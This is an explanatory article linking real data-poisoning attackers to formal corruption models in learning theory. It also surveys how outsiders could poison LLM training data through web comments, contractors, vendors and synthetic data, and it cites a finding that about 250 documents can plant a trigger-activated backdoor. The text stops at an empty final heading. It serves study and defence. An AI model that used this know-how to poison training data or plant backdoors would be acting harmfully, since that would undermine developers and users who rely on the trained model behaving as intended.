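# Matching real data-poisoning attackers to formal noise and corruption models

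## Data poisoning, corrupted examples and what a learning guarantee promises

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or addition of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines it as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data and either inserts new samples or modifies existing ones. Training data can also be corrupted without an attacker, through human error, ambiguous cases and broken sensors. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what algorithms can learn from examples and how much data and computation they need, addresses both problems with guarantees, which are proofs that a learner will still find a good rule as long as the bad data stays within stated limits. Whether those limits fit a given crowdworker, website commenter or data supplier is an empirical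 question that a proof cannot settle.

### Examples, labels and error

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) introduces the setting with a child and a picture book. An adult tells the child whether each picture shows a dog. The picture is an instance, "dog" or "not a dog" is its label, and the two together make a training example. An unknown probability distribution determines how often each picture turns up, so spaniels might be common and wolves rare. The child, or the algorithm, has to find a rule that also works on new pictures. A rule's error rate is the probability that it mislabels a new picture from the same distribution. The rule may not work under a different distribution. In Servedio's illustration, an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest.

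A learner picks its rule from a model class, the set of rules it can represent, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two or all possible settings of one neural network. The standard method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples and hope that it makes few mistakes elsewhere. Even the best rule in the class may make mistakes, so theorists often measure a learner by its slack (ε), the extra error it may have beyond that of the best rule, which shrinks with more data. If the class contains a perfect rule, the slack is the learner's error rate.

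No learner can be guaranteed to be perfect, because its sample may miss rare cases or be badly unrepresentative by chance. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework therefore requires only that a learner be "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most ε. More examples can bring δ and ε arbitrarily close to zero, provided the labels have a pattern to learn. Servedio points out that no amount of data would help if a fair coin chose every label.

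Language models fit the same scheme. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The text so far is the instance, and the next token is the label. Nobody labels the examples separately, so whoever writes the text also writes the labels.

### Where large models take in outside data

Developers of general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must cover public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including text from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and from the company's own crawler. Anthropic's *Public Summary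 of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl, along with datasets from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site HuggingFace.

Web pretraining is the training stage open to the most potential attackers, because the owner of any crawled site can add text to the data, and so can strangers who post on that site. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid disturbing live sites, they replaced existing comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, then ran the result through the text extraction and filters used to build one open training corpus. By multiplying the probabilities at each step, they estimated that an attempt on a randomly chosen page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus.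 Even a small percentage can matter at this scale, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus. The commenter has little direct control over the outcome, because site owners decide whether to host comments, crawler operators decide what to capture and developers decide what to filter. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that there is too much data for people to audit exhaustively by hand.

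After pretraining, developers tune the model on instruction data, which pairs prompts with good replies. This set is orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus but has a massive effect on the model's behaviour, according to *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025). Hired people produce much of it. OpenAI mentions vendors and "experienced professionals", and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate to attorneys. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer who took such work through the data company Mercor. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, and her managers called the customer only "the client". Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

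An attacker at this stage has to get hired first, which for that writer involved a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) likewise states that attacks on the later stages require access that an arbitrary web user lacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries could still infiltrate the contractors who supply tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of planting text on the web.

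Preference comparisons come from people who choose the better of the alternative answers they are shown, and the developer then trains the model towards the kind of answer they chose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes workers the company engages through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Ordinary users can also add to the training data. Anthropic may train on a chat if the user presses a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise gives permission, and OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations, subject to the user's settings.

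Developers also buy or license datasets. Both companies report using private datasets from third parties, and neither names the suppliers. The people who can write to such a dataset include the vendor's staff, everyone the vendor collected material from and anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes between those who create data, those who host it, those who define a collection without necessarily storing it, and those who train on it. Those who train on the data can see little of what creators and hosts change.

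Synthetic data, which other models generate, can carry outside corruption into a new model even when the developer produces the data in-house. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to make some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, so a flaw planted in one of the older models could pass into the newer one. It is hard to establish from outside how many people handled any of this data. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) criticizes public summaries as vague and incomplete and counts 46 models with none.

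### The four parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee about corrupted data combines an assumption about how the corruption arises, a corruption rate η (the fraction of labels, examples or sources that are corrupt), a measure of success and a bound. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents a classic result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in which all four are easy to identify.

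The assumption is that pure chance flips labels, as if someone tossed the same biased coin for each example. The rate η may be anything below one half, and the learner knows some ceiling on it, η_max. Success means a low error rate on clean examples, even though the training examples are dirty. The bound, for a class of K rules that includes a perfect one, is that the rule with the fewest training mistakes has error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of training examples reaches

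2 ln(2K/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η_max)²).

Suppose a rule has true error rate R and each label is flipped at random with probability η. The rule disagrees with the label it sees if the rule is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability (1 − η)R, or if the rule is right and the label is flipped, which has probability η(1 − R). Its apparent error rate is therefore η + (1 − 2η)R on average. Random flips pull every rule's apparent error rate towards one half and narrow the gaps between rules, but on average they never change the order. With enough data to detect the smaller gaps, the best rule still has the lowest apparent error rate. For 1,000 rules, a flip rate of at most 20%, and ε and δ both at 5%, about 23,500 examples are enough.

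Changing any one part of the guarantee changes what it promises. Raising the ceiling on the corruption rate from 20% to 40% means the learner needs about 212,000 examples, nine times as many. Tightening only the error bound, from 5% to 1%, multiplies the original number by 25. If success is measured by the error on each kind of picture instead of the average error, the guarantee no longer holds, because a rule with 4% error overall may be wrong about every wolf.

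The learning guarantee weakens most when the assumption about corruption changes. Suppose chance still decides which examples can be tampered with, but an attacker may now replace both the picture and the label with anything. Diochnos reproduces a theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that no learner can guarantee error below ε on every distribution once the corruption rate η reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an ε of 5%, that threshold is about 4.8%.

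The proof needs only two candidate rules. In this example, they agree on everything except wolves, which make up 5% of all pictures. The attacker controls 4.8% of the data and uses all of it for wolves with the wrong label. Correctly labelled wolves make up 5% of the remaining 95.2%, which is also 4.8% of the data. The learner therefore gets wolves under both labels equally often, and more data doesn't help it tell which label is right. Whichever rule it chooses, the other could be correct, in which case it would mislabel every wolf. So a learner with enough data can tolerate 20% random corruption, but no amount of data is enough to overcome this deliberate corruption of 4.8%.

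The corruption rate measures poison as a fraction of the data, but poison can also be measured as a fixed poison count (m), the absolute number of corrupted examples. Souly and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing a fixed number of poisoned documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A developer who tolerated a corruption rate of up to 0.001% would have rejected the smallest model's data and accepted the largest's, although 250 documents compromised both models.

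Theorems guarantee less for systems of this size than the algebra suggests. NIST states that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that most advances in defence are empirical. Angluin and Laird's result assumes that the learner finds the rule in its class that makes the fewest mistakes, and that the class contains a perfect rule. Nobody has shown that training a large language model meets either condition. Impossibility results carry over better because they apply to every algorithm, but they concern the worst possible distribution, and the real one may be easier to learn.

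### Accident, carelessness and intent

Diochnos lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines, sensor failure and deliberate manipulation as causes of bad labels. Carelessness falls between honest accident and sabotage, and paid data work creates many opportunities for it. The writer in 凤凰网's feature accepted a second assignment, rating chatbot conversations, on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, and worked until she had to sleep. The article does not suggest that her ratings were wrong, but working hours like those are likely to produce some careless ratings.

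A learning guarantee does not depend on why a label is wrong, because the algorithm receives only examples. An exhausted worker who clicks at random and a saboteur who clicks at random out of spite produce labels with the same statistics, so any guarantee that covers one covers the other. An honest worker who never reads to the end and always prefers the longer answer makes mistakes that concentrate in one region of the data, as a deliberate attacker's might. A theorem that assumes labels are flipped by coin toss does not apply to those mistakes. Theorists often use "adversary" as a figure of speech for whatever process corrupts the data. Diochnos says that he sometimes personifies a noise mechanism in this way even when the modification is purely random.

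Motive is still some evidence of the pattern of corruption. Unlike a tired worker, a saboteur may study the developer's filters and adjust, so the pattern in a saboteur's data last month is a weaker guide to next month's. Motive also suggests where to look for damage, since someone who wants a model to praise one product has no reason to spoil its answers about anything else.

The assumption that fits may differ for a crowdworker paid by the task, an annotator with an agenda, a stranger posting comments, an artist protecting pictures from scrapers and an intruder in a data vendor's systems. If a developer assumes a stronger attacker than the real one, they use extra data or lose accuracy guarding against a threat that never comes. If they assume a weaker one, the theorem is still true, but its guarantee doesn't cover the real attack. The developer may not notice the attack. Souly and colleagues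 point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

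## The formal models, from random label flips to chosen replacements

Random label flips and an attacker who fills the data with mislabelled wolves belong to different models of corruption, and theorists use several more. Each model fixes what the corrupting process may change, who picks the examples to corrupt, and whether one corruption may depend on another. Theorists then work out the lowest error a learner can guarantee, both with unlimited computing time and with an efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. These two error levels can be far apart. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that a brute-force search for the rule with the fewest disagreements with the data achieves an error within a constant factor of the corruption rate, even against very strong adversaries,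 but that this search typically takes too long to run.

### Random classification noise

*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) introduced the mildest model, which flips each label independently with the same probability η < 1/2 and leaves the inputs unchanged.

With unlimited computing time and enough data, a learner can bring its error arbitrarily close to zero, and efficient algorithms can often do the same. Angluin and Laird gave one for k-CNF formulas, which are checklists where every item must hold and each item offers up to k alternatives. Servedio describes a more general method that Michael Kearns published in 1998. It applies to any algorithm that needs only statistics about the data, such as the fraction of examples that have pointed ears and the label "dog", and not the individual examples. If such an algorithm can learn a class of rules efficiently from clean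 data, that class can also be learned efficiently under random flips, as long as the flip rate is below one half. Kearns showed that many known learning algorithms have a version of this kind. For halfspaces, the rules that separate two classes with a single flat boundary, Avrim Blum and colleagues later devised an efficient algorithm that can be put in this form. Parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of features in some hidden subset are present, are an exception. They are easy to learn from clean labels, but the fastest algorithm in Servedio's survey for learning them from randomly flipped labels takes nearly exponential time.

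Random flips do so little lasting harm because they cancel out. Suppose a perfect rule and a flawed one disagree on 2% of pictures. In a sample of 10,000, they disagree on 200, and a 20% flip rate corrupts about 40 of those labels. The perfect rule then matches about 160 of the 200 labels and the flawed rule about 40, a lead of 120 with a standard deviation of about 11. With a million examples, the lead grows a hundredfold to 12,000, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold, to about 113. A larger sample therefore makes it less likely that chance will put the flawed rule ahead.

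An adversary who may choose 20% of the labels to flip can flip 2,000 labels in the smaller sample and needs to flip only 200 to make the flawed rule look perfect. In the larger sample, the adversary can flip 200,000 and needs to flip 20,000. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but these flips all favor the flawed rule, and they make up the same share of the data at any sample size.

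### Class-conditional noise and the unbiased loss correction

Under class-conditional noise, each class has its own probability of a label flip. Suppose annotators miss 30% of dogs and mistake 10% of other animals for dogs, so that η_dog = 0.3 and η_other = 0.1. An animal's chance of getting the wrong label depends only on its class. The labels flip independently of one another, and the pictures don't change.

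Natarajan and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), showed how a learner that knows the two flip rates can correct for them. Training lowers the average loss, a penalty for each prediction that in the simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The correction replaces this loss with another whose average over the random flips equals the original loss on the true labels.

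For a given prediction, let L_dog and L_other be the losses if the animal really is a dog or really is something else. Let C_dog and C_other be the corrected losses that the learner applies when the label in the data reads "dog" or "other". A real dog keeps its label with probability 1 − η_dog, and another animal keeps its label with probability 1 − η_other, so the corrected losses must satisfy

(1 − η_dog) C_dog + η_dog C_other = L_dog

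η_other C_dog + (1 − η_other) C_other = L_other.

These are two equations in two unknowns, and they have the solution

C_dog = [(1 − η_other) L_dog − η_dog L_other] / (1 − η_dog − η_other)

C_other = [(1 − η_dog) L_other − η_other L_dog] / (1 − η_dog − η_other),

provided the two rates add up to less than one. For the prediction "dog", L_dog is 0 and L_other is 1, which gives C_dog = −0.5 and C_other ≈ 1.17. On a real dog the prediction then costs 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.17 = 0 on average, and on another animal it costs 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 1.17 = 1. Both averages equal the true losses, although the learner never finds out which labels were wrong.

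This argument relies on independence in two places. The equations apply one flip rate to every animal in a class, so within a class, whether a label flips must not depend on the picture. Suppose instead that wolves make up a tenth of the other animals, and that annotators call every wolf a dog and label everything else in that class correctly. The average flip rate for the class is still 10%. But a rule that calls wolves dogs now gets a corrected loss of −0.5 for each wolf when its true loss is 1, so the correction rewards a mistake it should penalize.

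The learner also has to replace the expected loss with an average over its sample, and that average is reliable only if flips on different examples are independent, or nearly so. Suppose a single coin toss decided whether all the dogs in the dataset were mislabeled or none were. Each corrected loss would still be right on average over many such datasets, but the learner has only one, and more examples governed by the same toss would not help.

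Even when both conditions hold, the correction requires more data. In this example the corrected losses range from −0.5 to 1.5, twice the original spread, so standard bounds require about four times as many examples. That number grows without limit as the sum of the two rates approaches one. With enough data and unlimited computing time, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the best rule in its class. For some common losses, including the logistic loss, the corrected problem is still convex, so efficient optimization methods cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

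### Massart noise

Massart noise, named after the statistician Pascal Massart, lets the flip probability vary from picture to picture. An adversary may set it to zero for spaniels and 45% for huskies, as long as no picture's probability exceeds a fixed ceiling η below one half. Each label still flips at random, independently of the others, and the adversary cannot alter the pictures.

The correct label is therefore the more likely one for every picture, and a perfect rule has the fewest expected disagreements. However, a less accurate rule can have fewer expected disagreements than a more accurate one, which cannot happen under random classification noise. Suppose only huskies' labels flip, at a rate of 45%. A rule that is wrong only about huskies, which are 5% of all pictures, has just 0.5 percentage points more disagreements than the perfect rule, because it disagrees with 55% of husky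 labels instead of 45%. A rule that is wrong only about a rare breed of spaniel, 1% of all pictures, has 1 percentage point more, even though it is wrong about fewer pictures. If the class contains a perfect rule, a learner with unlimited computing time can still get arbitrarily close to it, because each point of true error adds at least 1 − 2η points of disagreement.

For halfspaces, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) found an efficient algorithm whose predictions disagree with at most a fraction η + ε of the noisy labels. The best halfspace may disagree with far fewer if most flip rates are well below the ceiling η. A learner with unlimited computing time can match the best halfspace, but later proofs show that no efficient algorithm that uses only statistics about the data can improve on the η + ε guarantee in general.

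### Malicious noise and Huber contamination

Malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, is the model behind the mislabelled wolves. The adversary gains control of each example with probability η and may replace it with anything, including a picture that would never occur in the clean data. The adversary cannot choose which examples to corrupt, but knows the true rule, the distribution, the examples drawn so far and the learning algorithm's internal state.

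Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, had accidental errors in mind as well as sabotage. Their examples are an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable communication equipment. They chose a worst-case model because a hardware fault may be rare but still corrupt data unpredictably, so it is hard to justify assuming that errors have a convenient form.

Their threshold for the corruption rate, η = ε/(1 + ε), can be rearranged to give the lowest error a learner can guarantee at a given rate. The wolf attack works when the learner sees as many wrongly labelled wolves as correctly labelled ones. If wolves make up a share p of all pictures, that happens when (1 − η)p = η, so the limit is η/(1 − η). At η = 0.1, the share is one ninth. Out of 1,000 examples, the adversary controls about 100, and the other 900 include about 100 correctly labelled wolves. A deterministic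 rule always gives the same answer to the same picture, so if it picks the wrong answer for wolves, its error is one ninth, or 11.1%.

Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements achieves this limit. The true rule disagrees with at most the adversary's 100 examples, so the chosen rule also disagrees with at most 100. Even if those are all clean examples, it is wrong on 100 of 900, or 11.1%. The 900 are a fair sample of clean data because coin flips selected them, so with enough data and a suitably limited class of rules, the chosen rule's error on new pictures will be about 11.1% or lower.

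Finding that rule efficiently is a separate problem. Kearns and Li found an efficient algorithm that achieves the best possible noise tolerance on symmetric functions, which depend only on how many features are present. They also showed how to convert any efficient learner into one that tolerates some malicious noise. Servedio reports that the converted learner can handle a noise rate of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the original learner needs. If the original needs 1,000 examples, this rate is about 0.7%. Later work improves on this rate for halfspaces when the data follow certain well-behaved distributions, but Servedio considers it quite challenging to improve on the general rate without such an assumption.

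Huber contamination has a similar form and an older origin, a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber on estimating the centre of a distribution from bad measurements. With probability 1 − η an example comes from the clean distribution D, and with probability η it comes from an arbitrary distribution E:

(1 − η)D + ηE.

The adversary designs both the pictures and the labels in E, but must fix E before the sample is drawn. Each example then has the same chance of coming from E, independently of the others. The wolf attack still works, since E can consist entirely of wolves with the wrong label. The limit for deterministic rules is therefore η/(1 − η) here as well, and the malicious adversary's ability to watch earlier examples does not raise it. The efficient algorithms that tolerate malicious noise also work here, because a malicious adversary could draw its examples from E.

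### Nasty noise

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) lets the adversary see the whole clean sample, choose which examples to corrupt and replace them with anything. Coin flips no longer determine which examples stay clean, but the number of corrupted examples in a sample of size n must follow a binomial distribution with parameters n and η. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) sets a simpler limit, allowing the adversary to change at most a fraction η of the sample.

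The freedom to choose matters because it lets the adversary remove evidence. A malicious adversary can only add wrong labels, and cannot decide which clean examples are missing. A nasty adversary who relabels a wolf removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. Suppose η = 0.1, the learner has 1,000 examples, and wolves are 20% of all pictures. The adversary relabels 100 of the 200 wolves, so the learner again sees 100 correct labels and 100 wrong ones. A deterministic rule that guesses wrong now has an error of 20%. The attack works whenever half the wolves fit within the adversary's allowance, so it can cause an error of up to 2η.

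Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements also achieves this limit. The true rule disagrees with at most 100 examples in the corrupted sample, so the chosen rule does too. The chosen rule may also be wrong about the 100 original examples that the adversary replaced. It therefore makes at most 200 mistakes on the clean sample of 1,000, or 20%.

Bshouty and colleagues' general learning algorithm may be inefficient, but they also showed that efficient algorithms can learn a fairly wide family of classes under nasty noise.

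### The agnostic model

The 20% attack on the wolves changed only labels, so weaker adversaries who cannot change the pictures could also carry it out. Bshouty and colleagues defined a model of this kind of adversary, nasty classification noise, in which the adversary sees the sample and chooses which labels to change. The agnostic model, developed by David Haussler (1992) and by Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie (1994), is similar, except that the adversary must choose the changes before seeing the sample.

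In the version in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), the adversary commits to a way of labelling pictures that differs from the true rule with probability at most η. The learner then receives independent examples, with pictures from the clean distribution and labels from the adversary. The wrong labels may follow any pattern, including all falling on one kind of picture. To carry out the wolf attack, the adversary labels each wolf picture by tossing a fair coin.

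In the original version, picture and label can come from any joint distribution, so there need not be a true rule, and the same picture may appear under both labels. The learner's error must be at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of the best rule in the learner's class on that same distribution.

The guarantee measures error against the corrupted labels, which Blanc distinguishes from error against the original truth. Suppose a perfect rule exists and the adversary corrupts 10% of the labels. The rule with the fewest disagreements then has an error of at most about 10% on data with the same corruption, which is the best anyone can promise. In the wolf example, though, the same rule may be wrong about 20% of pictures when judged by the true answers. The 10% figure is useful for predicting what annotators will say, but a developer who wants correct answers should look at the 20% figure.

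Efficient agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes. Servedio reports that an efficient agnostic algorithm for conjunctions (lists of features that must all be present) would also yield an efficient algorithm for learning DNF formulas (several such lists combined as alternatives). Researchers have been looking for an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, even from clean labels, since Valiant's 1984 paper. The fastest agnostic algorithm in the survey for conjunctions with n features takes time roughly exponential in the square root of n.

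### Rules that toss their own coins

The limits of η/(1 − η) and 2η apply to deterministic rules, which must choose one answer for all wolves. A randomized rule can call half of them dogs. In the malicious example, it is then wrong about half of the one ninth, or 5.6%, whichever answer is true. An earlier paper, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, showed that randomized rules can tolerate slightly more malicious noise than deterministic ones. Blanc proved that they can reach half the deterministic limit for every class that is learnable from clean data, with a reasonable number of examples. Servedio gives the largest tolerable rate of malicious noise as 2ε/(1 + 2ε) because that rate corresponds to the limit for randomized rules. The corresponding rate for deterministic rules is ε/(1 + ε).

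For nasty noise at η = 0.1, Blanc proved that a learner that must work for every distribution can guarantee only 15%, rather than the 10% that halving the deterministic limit would give. A learner that knows how often each kind of picture occurs can reach 10%, and a clean, unlabelled sample somewhat larger than the labelled one is enough to learn this. So a trustworthy collection of unlabelled pictures can partly make up for labelled data that an attacker has tampered with. In the agnostic model, the limit measured against the truth also falls to 10%, without such a sample.

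Blanc's results show that the choice of noise model matters more for randomized learners than for deterministic ones. Among deterministic learners, choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training examples is optimal under malicious, nasty and agnostic noise, so a developer can do this without knowing which noise model is right. No single randomized learner is optimal for both malicious and agnostic noise.

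The worst cases also depend on one picture appearing often. Blanc shows that if no picture is common, a deterministic rule can do about as well as a randomized one by fixing the result of the coin toss for each picture in advance.

### Two meanings of "oblivious"

In most of this theory, "oblivious" refers to when the adversary acts. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) calls an adversary oblivious if it corrupts the distribution before the sample is drawn, and adaptive if it sees the sample first. Huber contamination and the agnostic model are oblivious. Nasty noise and nasty classification noise are adaptive. Malicious noise falls in between, because the adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones.

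Work on regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class, uses "oblivious" in a different sense. There, oblivious noise may be enormous and may affect most of the data, but it must be independent of the inputs. Suppose someone adds wild amounts to 90% of the prices in a housing dataset without looking at the houses. The added amounts are unrelated to floor area, so a suitable method can still recover how price depends on size. D'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2021) showed in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* that efficient recovery is possible even as the uncorrupted share of the data shrinks towards zero, if the sample grows fast enough.

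An attacker who decides in advance to mislabel every wolf is oblivious only in the timing sense. The corruption depends on what is in the picture, so the regression result would not apply, even to a similar attack on numbers. A reader who confused the two senses could conclude that a learner will tolerate 90% corruption when a tenth of that is enough to mislead it. From here on, "oblivious" refers to timing.

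### Ordering the models

One adversary is at least as strong as another if the first can imitate anything the second does at the same corruption rate. By this test, random classification noise is a special case of class-conditional noise with equal rates. Class-conditional noise is a special case of Massart noise if both rates are below one half. If one rate exceeds one half, the two models are not comparable, because most labels in that class are wrong and Massart noise never allows this.

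The models stronger than Massart noise cannot all be ranked against each other. An agnostic adversary can imitate Massart noise by using the same flip probabilities. A Huber adversary can do so by making E a copy of the clean data in which a picture with flip probability q gets the wrong label with probability q/η. But neither can always imitate the other. If wolves are 10% of all pictures, an agnostic adversary with η = 0.1 can mislabel all of them, whereas under Huber contamination most of the correctly labelled wolves remain. A Huber adversary can insert pictures that never occur naturally, but an agnostic adversary cannot. Malicious noise and nasty classification noise are not comparable either, for the same reasons. A nasty adversary can imitate all the others.

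This order ranks adversaries by what they can do, and some of the differences disappear when we consider only what efficient algorithms can learn. All of these models measure corruption in single examples, so a supplier whose whole delivery is corrupt needs a different model, untrusted batches. The table lists each adversary after any weaker ones. Its error column measures error against the truth and assumes unlimited computing time, ample data, a deterministic rule and a class that contains a perfect rule.

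| Model | What may change | Who picks the examples | Are corruptions independent? | Lowest guaranteed error at η = 0.1 | Not comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Labels | Chance, at one rate | Yes | Near 0% | None |
| Class-conditional noise | Labels | Chance, at one rate per class | Yes, given the class | Near 0% | Massart noise, if one class's rate exceeds one half |
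| Massart noise | Labels | Chance, at rates the adversary sets | Yes, given the picture | Near 0% | Class-conditional noise, if one class's rate exceeds one half |
| Huber contamination | Pictures and labels | Chance | Yes, but the adversary designs picture and label together | 11.1% | Agnostic model, nasty classification noise |
| Malicious noise | Pictures and labels | Chance | No, the adversary may react to earlier examples | 11.1% | Agnostic model, nasty classification noise |
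| Agnostic model | Labels | Adversary, before the sample is drawn | Yes, given the picture | 20% | Huber contamination, malicious noise |
| Nasty classification noise | Labels | Adversary, after seeing the sample | No | 20% | Huber contamination, malicious noise |
| Nasty noise | Pictures and labels | Adversary, after seeing the sample | No | 20% | None |

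## Who picks the corrupted examples and what the attacker sees first

Unlike a malicious adversary, a nasty adversary can pick which examples to corrupt and see the whole sample before acting. Real attackers may have only one of these powers. A data vendor's employee who quietly relabels every record on one subject as it arrives chooses the examples but may never see the finished dataset. Someone who studies a public dataset and then plants new pages for its next release has seen a lot of data but cannot remove any of it. The table separates the two powers.

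| | Chance picks the examples | The adversary picks the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acts before sampling | Huber contamination | Total-variation noise, agnostic model |
| Acts after seeing the whole sample | Strong malicious noise | Nasty noise, nasty classification noise |

Strong malicious noise is malicious noise in which the adversary sees the whole sample, and knows which examples were randomly selected for corruption, before replacing any of them. Total-variation noise is the oblivious counterpart of nasty noise. The adversary may move up to a fraction η of the clean distribution's probability anywhere, for instance from correctly labelled wolves to mislabelled ones. Ordinary malicious noise falls between the two rows of the left column.

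### Choosing the examples when the distribution is unknown

Blanc, Huang and colleagues proved that letting the attacker choose which examples to corrupt makes only a limited difference to efficient learners that have to work for every distribution. If an efficient algorithm guarantees an error of at most R under malicious noise at rate η, then another efficient algorithm guarantees an error of about (1 − η)R + η under nasty noise at the same rate.

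The main step in the proof is to treat the removal of clean examples as a change in the distribution. In the earlier attack on a sample of 1,000, a nasty adversary relabels 100 of the 200 wolves, which leaves 900 clean examples, including 100 wolves. A malicious adversary would produce the same data if wolves were only one ninth of all pictures. A learner that can handle malicious noise on any distribution has an error of at most R on that one. The 900 clean examples represent 90% of the original distribution, and in the worst case the learner is wrong about all of the missing 10%, for a total error of 0.9R + 0.1. If R is 11.1%, the deterministic limit under malicious noise, the total is 20%, which is the deterministic limit under nasty noise.

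Blanc later showed that no general conversion can add less error. At η = 0.1, applying the formula to the randomized limit of 5.6% under malicious noise gives 15%, exactly the randomized limit under nasty noise when the distribution is unknown.

The equivalence also extends older results to nasty noise. Kearns and Li's method for making any efficient learner tolerate a little malicious noise also works against an adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt, at a noise rate of the same order.

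### Choosing the examples when the distribution is fixed

Many efficient algorithms are guaranteed to work on only one distribution, such as one in which every combination of features is equally common. The argument about missing wolves fails for these algorithms, because removing examples produces a distribution that the guarantee does not cover.

For this setting, Blanc, Huang and colleagues proved that the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, they constructed a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is arguably the weakest assumption in cryptography.

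Each rule in the class has a secret string of bits. On some inputs, called the key side, the correct label is one bit of the string, and each bit is the label for a large block of inputs. On all other inputs, called the value side, a pseudorandom function produces the labels. The function's key depends on the secret string, and its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without that key. An efficient learner therefore has to recover the string from the key side.

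A malicious adversary cannot stop the learner. The examples it gets to corrupt are chosen at random, so most of the correct examples in each block remain, and the adversary can only add examples with the opposite label. When the learner finds many examples of both labels in one block, it marks that bit as unknown. The strings belong to an error-correcting code, so the learner can use the remaining bits to narrow the possibilities to a short list and then test each candidate on the value side.

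Every string in the class consists mostly of zeros, so a nasty adversary needs few corruptions to relabel all the examples in the blocks that stand for a one. The learner then sees only zeros, whatever the string was, and the value side looks like coin tosses.

This gap does not depend on whether the adversary sees the data. The learner succeeds even under strong malicious noise, where the adversary sees all the data. The successful attack uses a strategy that an agnostic adversary could also carry out without ever seeing the sample.

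The gap exists only when computing time is limited, since a brute-force search would cope with either adversary. Blanc, Huang and colleagues also call their class of rules artificial, and the corruption rates in their proof are tiny. To guarantee a ratio of at least two, they set the nasty rate at about 0.0015% and the malicious rate at about 0.013%. The result rules out any general theorem that fixed-distribution algorithms are safe when an attacker can choose the examples, but it does not imply that a typical one will fail.

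### Learners that discard contradictions

The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictory examples. If the same picture is labeled "dog" once and "not a dog" once, such a learner discards both copies.

If a learner discards pairs of identical examples with opposite labels, a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using twice as many corrupted examples. To replace a clean example, the adversary adds a copy with the opposite label, which makes the learner discard both, and then adds a second corrupted example as the replacement. A learner of this kind that tolerates 10% malicious noise on a fixed distribution can therefore be converted into one that tolerates almost 5% nasty noise on the same distribution, with nearly the same error. Blanc, Huang and colleagues also proved that, assuming one-way functions exist, no general conversion can preserve more than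 half of the tolerated noise rate.

Contradictory pairs don't affect algorithms that use only correlations between features and labels, because the two labels cancel. In ordinary training with the logistic loss, however, each pair pulls the predicted probability towards one half. A developer could delete the pairs before training, but would then need a malicious-noise guarantee that covers the deletion as well as the training. The learner that recovers the secret string would do worse after this deletion, because it uses the pairs as evidence of tampering.

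### Seeing the data first

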